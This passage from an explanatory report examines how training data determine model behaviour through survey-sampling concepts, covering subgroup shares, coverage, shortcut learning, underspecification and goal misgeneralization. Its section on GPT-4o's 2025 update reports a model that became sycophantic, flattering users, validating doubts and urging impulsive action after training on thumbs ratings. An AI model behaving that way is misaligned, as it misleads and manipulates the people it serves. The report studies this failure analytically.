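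Neyman's rule for allocating survey samples would give night photographs exactly 10 percent here, because both groups are equally variable. In a survey, chance errors in separate groups partly cancel when the pollster averages the groups, so a group's variance counts in proportion to the square of its population share. Mistakes on night photographs do not cancel mistakes on day photographs, so they count in proportion to the share itself, which gives a small group more weight. Survey reasoning still works if the goal is to minimize these share-weighted mistakes rather than the error in the survey's average.

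Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, including skin lesions grouped by the patient's age and book reviews grouped by genre. Average error stayed fairly flat across many ways of dividing the training set among groups, but the errors of individual groups changed a lot. For the skin lesions, average error rose when patients aged 55 and over made up less than about 20 percent of the training set. In an image task with animals and vehicles as the groups, nearly all of a group's improvement came from its own examples. For the book reviews, the total number of training examples also mattered.

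The fitted curves followed these trends, but their estimated parameters were unstable. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to predict which mix of genres in a training set of 40,000 would minimize error on whichever genre had the higher error. Across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 percent. The formula also treats all examples from a group as interchangeable, although a few rare ones can have large effects.

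### Groups whose share makes no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that a model's accuracy on some groups barely depends on their share of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

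The usual explanations did not predict which groups would be sensitive. Some groups that were rare in the original training data gained nothing from a larger share, and neither did some on which the model had started out badly. A better predictor was whether the network already represented the groups differently. The last layers of a classifier turn each input into a list of numbers, and Alloula and colleagues measured how far these lists differed between two groups with the same label. They call the largest difference in probability between the groups ε. If the network's representation stays fixed, they prove that a change in the groups' shares can alter a group's accuracy by at most

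2ε + the change in overall accuracy

In a toy example, a network learns to tell whether a handwritten digit, colored red or green, is even or odd. Leaving the red digits out of the training data hardly matters, since the network has learned to ignore color, but omitting the digits above five matters a great deal, because a network never trained on an 8 has no way to learn that it is even.

The measure also worked for two large radiology models. Balancing the fine-tuning data by type of X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race did little, as expected from the models' representations. The effects were mostly small, and all the tasks had only two possible labels. Still, the results suggest that a table of group counts cannot show how much another hundred examples would help, because that depends on what the network has already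 learned to distinguish.

### Miniature and coverage samples compared

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used US Census Bureau data from 2018 to test how much accuracy a model loses outside the population that its training data represents in miniature. The model predicted the logarithm of a person's income from nine characteristics, including age, education and hours worked. They trained on four fifths of a sample of 195,665 people from California and tested on the rest, repeating this five times so that everyone was in a test set once.

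The researchers drew samples of 31,306 people from each training set of 156,532. They built the miniature by dividing people into 54 groups by age, sex and race and sampling each group in proportion to its size. They built coverage samples in two ways. One gave people a higher chance of selection if few others resembled them, and the other used a mathematical procedure that favors sets of people who differ from one another. They then fitted the same linear model to each sample.

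| Training data | Average squared error in California |
|---|---|
| All 156,532 people | 0.7912 |
| Miniature sample | 0.7915 |
| Coverage sample, favoring sets of different people | 0.7989 |
| Coverage sample, favoring unusual people | 0.8321 |

In California, models trained on the miniature did almost as well as models trained on five times as much data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, where models trained on the sample that favored unusual people beat those trained on the miniature in 41 of 50 places, with an average improvement of 4 percent. When the training data came from Massachusetts instead, the miniature again gave better results in that state and worse results elsewhere.

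As survey theory would suggest, a miniature of the population worked better in the experiment when the population stayed the same, and coverage helped when it changed. The size of this difference also depends on the model. If income were a linear function of the nine characteristics, both kinds of sample would lead to the same line, apart from chance. Because a line can only approximate the actual relationship, it fits best where the training data are densest. A more flexible model could fit the rest of the data more closely, so it might show a smaller difference between the samples. A sample's diversity alone doesn't predict how much accuracy is lost either. The sample that favored sets of different people was more diverse by both of the paper's measures than the one that favored unusual people, but it lost much less accuracy in California.

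### How often a fact appears in the text

For language models, the natural count is how often the training text mentions a fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000.

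Well-documented facts might also be easier for other reasons, so Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch after removing the documents relevant to some of the questions, which made up 30 percent of the training text. Accuracy on those questions fell, mainly where many documents had been removed. The number of relevant documents is therefore at least part of the reason that models are more accurate on well-documented facts.

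Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made the test more precise. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published the training text and many intermediate versions. They looked for facts that a model first got right at a particular point in training. They then went back to the version just before that point, replaced selected documents in the next stretch of text with unrelated ones, and repeated the training five times for each condition.

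Replacing documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris", lowered accuracy on these facts, but it remained 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentions either the subject or the answer stopped the models from learning the facts at all, but this changed 17 to 44 percent of the documents, compared with at most 5 percent for the first method. Other facts were hardly affected in either case. Moving relevant documents earlier in training made the models learn the facts sooner.

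The count of joint mentions predicts recall, but it measures the evidence for a fact imperfectly. Some of the knowledge that survived may have come from earlier text, which Nadkarni and colleagues didn't change, or from chains of documents that link the two names indirectly. Many documents also contain both names without stating the fact. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph and colleagues count a fact whenever its subject and object share a sentence, even if the sentence doesn't express the relation. Their models also recalled some facts with a count of zero. The researchers attribute this to guessing common answers and to learning from related facts, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also report in *Under the Influence*, where they removed facts and grammatical constructions from training text.

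The wording of the training text also matters. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked mentions of people, places and things through training and found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot. Its largest model was more accurate when the text had explicitly named both entities in a fact.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that learned facts in English and then continued training on Persian text. Removing sentences that mentioned both of a fact's entities did not guarantee that the fact was absent from the Persian text. A stricter removal that targeted the fact's subject lowered accuracy. As a control, removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference, so the loss came from the missing evidence rather than the smaller amount of text.

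### Do the data determine the behavior?

Findings like these support the stronger claim that a model's behavior depends mostly on its training data and less on the network's design and training method. The ImageNet replication fits this claim, since classifiers with very different designs, from a decade of research, fell close to a single line when their accuracy on the new test set was plotted against their accuracy on the original. Another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues also fits. They swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mention stereotyped professions, and the retrained models showed less gender bias.

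The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP and a standard ImageNet classifier both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet's own photographs. On sketches of the same classes, CLIP scored 60.2 percent and the classifier 25.2 percent. The difference could have come from the number or kind of training images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, or the loss function.

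Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate these causes. They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained models on these pictures with and without the captions. They compared the models' *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's accuracy on changed pictures exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. CLIP-style training with captions gave little or no advantage over ordinary training on the same pictures. They concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

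This is good evidence against the captions as the explanation. But OpenAI had not released CLIP's training pictures, so the experiments used smaller substitutes. "More diverse" also does not specify which pictures made the difference. The experiments measured average accuracy on a few benchmarks, so the finding does not imply that a dataset determines the rule a network learns.

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues later examined whether CLIP was robust simply because its training data contained pictures like those in the tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they took LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and removed pictures that were closer to the test pictures than anything in ImageNet. Models trained on the rest did worse on some tests but kept most of their overall accuracy, which suggested that close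 matches were not the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

Their next paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), sorted LAION by style instead. Models trained only on natural photographs did far worse on sketches, paintings and other renditions than models whose training data included such pictures. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from coverage. Removing the nearest matches had left many other drawings in the training set, enough for the network to learn what a drawn goldfish looks like.

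## Why can data that match the population still teach the wrong rule?

The number and coverage of training examples predict much of a model's accuracy, but a training set can match its population in every respect and still teach a model the wrong rule. The population itself may contain an association that the developers do not want the model to use. The labels may record something other than what the developers meant. Or several rules may fit the data equally well, so the data do not determine which one the model learns. Even collecting data on the entire population would not solve any of these problems, though survey methodology anticipates some of them.

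### An association that is true of the population

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma.

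Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Predicting low risk for them therefore matched the data but was dangerous as medical advice, because their risk would have been much higher without hospital care.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They still kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have survived more often because they received more care. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a single weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers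 risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too.

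Suppose that 5 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 25 percent would die if they stayed at home. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the 25 percent figure, but its records contain only the 5 percent, because doctors did not send these patients home. Collecting more records, even from every pneumonia patient, would only confirm the 5 percent figure.

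A survey methodologist could call this a coverage error. If the target population includes the patients whom hospitals will send home based on the model's predictions, the records omit part of it. Searching for more records cannot fill the gap, because these patients will not exist until a hospital acts on the model. Caruana and colleagues add that varying patients' care just to get better data is usually unethical.

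Whether the learned pattern is a mistake also depends on who uses it. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) said the pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before doctors used it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, which is what the model predicts. The data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which rule is intended.

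### A network that recognized the hospital

The unwanted association in the pneumonia records came from doctors' decisions, but such associations can also come from the way researchers combine data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH X-rays.

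Zech and colleagues measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the hospitals' pneumonia rates were so different, a model can do well on this measure just by identifying the hospital. About 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from the NIH. If someone picks one of each at random, the probability that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH is 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73, and a model that scores Mount Sinai X-rays higher then orders them correctly. With probability 0.25 both come from the same hospital, and guessing gets the order right half the time. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set.

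| Training X-rays | Both hospitals | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai | – | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | – | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |

The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places. But within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it did about as well as a network trained there alone. Most of its high overall score came from comparisons between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, its score fell to 0.815. Both single-hospital networks scored lower there, so training on both hospitals may have helped a little, but Indiana's X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to be sure.

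Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. To test whether a pneumonia detector would use this information, they built five new collections. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed. When both hospitals had the same rate, the detector did about equally well on new X-rays from the two hospitals and on those from Indiana. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the detector did better on new X-rays from the two hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

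This experiment is better evidence than the original comparison because its collections differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The researchers could not rule out that other differences between the hospitals also mattered. Still, a complete collection of both hospitals' X-rays would contain the same association, and a network that used it would score better on a random test set from that collection.

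Ordinary tests can even rank two models in the wrong order. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained models to predict which of two optimization programs would do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both programs use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them changes the prediction model's inputs but not the right answer. One model explained 85 percent of the variation in the outcome on the original functions, but only 23 percent on the stretched ones. A model that used only features unaffected by stretching explained 45 percent in both cases. A developer who tested only on the original functions would have picked the first model.

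### A label that measures something else

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

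Part of GPT-4o's training was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

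In the terms of total survey error, this is a problem of validity. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, while OpenAI wanted answers that were good for the user. The two often agree, but suppose that someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up from 60 percent of users. A flattering answer scores 0.4 and gets a thumbs-up from 90 percent. If the main signal has weight w and the thumbs have the remaining weight, the candid answer earns the higher total reward only if

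0.8w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w)

which means that w must be greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. If the developers lower w from 0.5 to 0.4, training begins to favor flattery. Collecting clicks from every user instead of a sample would make the 60 and 90 percent more precise, but it would leave the threshold where it is.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had much the same weakness as the new training signal, and a larger trial would have had it too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update because of the good results from users.

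OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial separately, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The general mechanism is still plausible. Survey researchers have long worried about questions that measure something close to the intended concept rather than the concept itself, and they usually check the answers against another measure of the same concept. OpenAI similarly promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and take its expert testers' impressions more seriously.

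A flawed measure can be a worse problem in reinforcement learning than in a survey. Reinforcement learning makes the model produce more of whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because the measure is flawed. A flawed survey question also distorts people's answers, but the pollster does not then seek out the people whose answers are most distorted.

### When several rules fit the data

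Now suppose that every label is correct and the population contains nothing misleading. The data may still fit more than one rule. Let R(f) be the risk of a model *f*, and let R_min be the lowest risk that any available model can reach. The models that are about equally good on the population form the set

F* = {f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

for some small ε. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models from this set. That does no harm if the models also behave alike on other inputs. If they do not, the developers get one of them more or less arbitrarily, because the test they use to choose a model gives them all the same score.

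The cows and camels from earlier are the smallest possible example. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. The photographs then include only two of the four combinations of animal and ground, and the table lists every rule that fits those two.

| Photograph | In the training data? | Go by the body | Go by the ground | "Camel" if hump or sand | "Camel" only if hump and sand |
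|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel | Cow | Camel | Cow |

If the population also lacks cows on sand and camels on grass, all four rules have zero risk, and even a census would not distinguish them. If the population does contain such photographs, their absence from the training data is an ordinary coverage error. Adding them would raise the loss of the three unwanted rules, although the network might still rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one.

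In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) use the term *underspecification gap* for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. One of their examples is a set of pictures in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. A person knows that the labels refer to the shape of the object, but this knowledge is not in the pictures. Always preferring shape would not solve the problem, because color may be a better guide for recognizing traffic signs.

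The same thing can happen to a formula with just two parameters. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so the number of infections grows roughly as

e^((β − 1/D)t)

Early case counts therefore determine the difference β − 1/D but not β and D separately. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak with D = 10, compared with less than 5 percent with D = 2. Even an exact count of every early case would barely distinguish between these forecasts. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

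### Why not fill every cell?

Collecting photographs of every combination of features quickly becomes impractical, because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Two features give only four combinations, but 20 features that are each present or absent, such as a hump, sand, a fence or a person in the picture, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A training set of 10,000 photographs can cover less than 1 percent of these, and each missing combination doubles the number of rules that fit the data. Developers also don't have a complete list of the features that a network could use, and some combinations may be impossible to photograph.

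This calculation makes the problem look worse than it often is, because it treats every conceivable rule as equally likely. Suppose a network could learn only 20 rules, each based on a single feature. One photograph of a camel with a hump would identify the right rule if the other 19 features had values typical of cow photographs, because every rule except the one about humps would get it wrong. More generally, if there are M candidate rules and every wrong one disagrees with the intended rule somewhere, M − 1 well-chosen examples can rule out all the wrong ones.

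The number of examples developers need therefore depends on which rules the network is likely to learn, and a table of feature frequencies does not contain that information. Even a photograph that logically rules out a shortcut may not train the network to drop it, because one photograph among 10,000 has very little influence on the average loss. The network could get that photograph wrong, or memorize it, and keep the shortcut.

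### Models that differ only in their random seed

Researchers can check for underspecification by training the same network several times and changing only the *seed*, the number the software uses to generate the random starting parameters and the random order of the examples. Because the training data stay the same, differences between the resulting models cannot come from coverage, sampling or labels.

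D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They then ran both groups through *stress tests*, sets of inputs designed to probe a particular kind of behavior. Some tests used artificially degraded versions of ImageNet's test images. Another, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

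| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the degraded ones. More pretraining data made BiT much more accurate on all of these tests, but its copies still differed from one another.

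The copies do not always differ much in accuracy, but copies with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual pictures. The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, yet two copies gave different answers to 51 percent of the pictures on average, compared with 16 percent on ordinary ImageNet.

Some variation between copies is pure chance, because any test set is finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how much. If copies make their mistakes independently on each picture, and a share εᵢ of them gets picture *i* wrong, the variance of their accuracy on *n* pictures is

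(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 50,000 pixelated pictures, this allows a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or 0.18 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 2.4 percentage points, which is too large for chance to explain.

Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of a smaller classifier on ImageNet and subtracted the chance component from the variation in their accuracy. The remaining standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the population behind the ordinary test set and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The copies were therefore almost equally accurate on the sampled population but differed more on sketches.

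The differences can be much larger for language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test examples, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer", but a model that only checks whether two sentences contain the same words would conclude that it does. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

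These copies all started from the same pretrained model, but D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times. The pretraining seed also affected how the models did on stress tests. In one task, the models had to decide who a pronoun referred to, and all 100 scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. The researchers then measured how closely each model's associations between professions and gender followed the actual share of women in those professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relationship with accuracy. A model could therefore do the task well without relying strongly on the stereotype.

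Evidence from medicine also supports this, but it is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data, but there were only 287 of these images. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier also varied more within individual skin-type groups, but chance could explain most of the extra variation.

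D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failures, such as the asthma rule. In a structural failure, the flaw makes a model more accurate on the population, so we should expect every accurate model to have it. In underspecification, the data are ambiguous, so the flaw may be strong in one copy of the model and weak in another, and a copy without it can be just as accurate on the ordinary test.

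The reverse inference is less safe, since copies that all behave alike may simply share a preference that the data do not justify. Teney and colleagues therefore trained several models together and forced them apart. For each pair, they added a penalty to the loss,

cos²(∇ₓf₁, ∇ₓf₂)

where ∇ₓf measures how much the output of model *f* changes with each part of the input. The penalty is highest when both models respond to the same changes and zero when their responses are unrelated. A second penalty kept the models from relying on patterns that do not occur in natural images. Trained this way to answer questions about pictures, three models gave the same answers to most ordinary questions but relied on different visual clues. Changing only the seed might not have revealed these alternatives.

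### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an *agent*, a network that chooses the character's actions, on 100,000 different levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

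The reward was therefore correct, unlike the thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, and the levels were highly varied. But in every level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

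The agent could also have learned to go to the wall. To check, the researchers built levels in which the character could pass through the wall at the end. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall".

The agent still picked up many coins by accident, because they often lay in its path. In a later study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive. Someone who saw only the 59 percent figure might conclude that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

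Langosco and colleagues then varied how many training levels had a coin in a random place. Altering 2 percent of the levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, and altering more strengthened the effect. If an agent that ignores coins gets about 55 percent of them by accident, ignoring them with 2 percent of levels altered would have lost it less than 1 percent of its total reward. The altered levels made the training set slightly less representative of the ordinary game, but they rewarded the agent for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

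A few altered cases are not always enough to teach the intended rule. In another game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers placed it at random within a small region around that corner, the agent still tended to head for the corner. It reliably looked for the cheese only when the region was quite large.

Much larger models can settle on an unintended rule in a similar way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten examples in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters in a sum and then gave the answer. Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked for the value of 6. The ten examples fit the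 intended rule and the rule "ask at least one question before answering" equally well, although the prompt's instructions favored the intended rule.

The CoinRun agents learned to run to the right whichever seed the researchers used, although looking for the coin would have worked equally well in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found a similar preference in a maze where the reward was a yellow line. When they then let the agent choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Color and shape were equally good guides to the reward in the training mazes, so the preference for color must have come from the network or the way it was trained.

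## Why do networks sometimes prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one?

The maze agent lost no reward in training by preferring color. Networks can also rely on a shortcut even when the intended rule fits the training data better. Suppose that in a set of animal photographs, the ground predicts the correct label 85 percent of the time and the animal's body predicts it 90 percent of the time. Based on these figures, we would expect a good classifier to rely mainly on the body. A network may rely on the ground much more than the figures justify, because the ground fills most of the picture and is easy to detect.

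*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two influences on which feature a network prefers. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Survey methods can estimate predictivity from a sample, but researchers took longer to isolate availability.

### Texture, simplicity and starvation

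In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Classifiers trained on ImageNet often identified the object by its texture, while people usually went by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a *texture bias*.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture in these pictures also covered the background, so the networks received more of it than of the shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept only 28 percent when they cut the photographs into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shapes. People kept 76 percent on the shuffled photographs.

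But shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared blurring images with warping their shapes, at strengths that made the categories about equally hard to tell apart. All five convolutional networks they tested, the same broad type as ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that these networks rely more on texture than on shape. The measure of damage used hand-designed image features, so a different measure might give a different result.

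The original test is also flawed because it scores the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so a model that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also let networks choose among all their usual classes instead of a short list. The networks then recognized the shape in only 4 percent of the original test pictures and the texture in 21 percent. The dispute is still open, and even a clear texture bias would not show that networks choose the less reliable feature, because these experiments did not control how well shape and texture predicted ImageNet's labels.

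In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined two small pictures into one, pairing a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck, so that either half was enough to get every label right. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the car or truck made no difference. This tendency to rely on the simpler feature is known as *simplicity bias*. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the bias persisted with larger networks, regularization and combining several networks. It also finds networks that do use the car or truck, so networks can represent that feature, but ordinary training tends not to find it.

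Researchers disagree about what "simple" means here. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions, such as a function changing slowly with the input or dividing the inputs into few regions. The data may also explain part of the tendency. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favor whatever patterns occur most often, and that natural data contain many simple ones.

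Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described *gradient starvation* in 2021. Under the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, the gradient an example sends to the network's output is proportional to 1 − p. Once an easy feature has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. The example then contributes one fiftieth as much to learning any other feature, however reliable that feature is. Hermann and colleagues point out that Pezeshki's measure of a feature's "strength" combined predictivity with availability, so the theory could not separate their effects.

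### Varying one and holding the other fixed

Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of yμ, so its sign tends to match the label. The larger μ is, the more often it matches:

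predictivity = Φ(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90 percent, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85 percent.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's *amplification*. Raising it resembles making an object larger in a photograph, or repeating the same information in many pixels, and it leaves predictivity unchanged. The researchers could also change a feature's *nesting* by passing its part of the input through one or more random network layers first. A model then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

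A perfect statistician would not ignore the shortcut in these data. Within each class the two features have a correlation of 0.6, and the optimal classifier weights the shortcut by μ_s − 0.6μ_c and the core feature by μ_c − 0.6μ_s. For predictivities of 85 and 90 percent, the weights are 0.27 and 0.66. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far a network goes beyond this. They recorded its answers ŷ, each +1 or −1, for 900 pairs of z_s and z_c spread evenly over a grid. With the answers coded this way, their score is

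reliance = |mean(ŷ × sign z_s)| − |mean(ŷ × sign z_c)|

A model's reliance is 1 if the model uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

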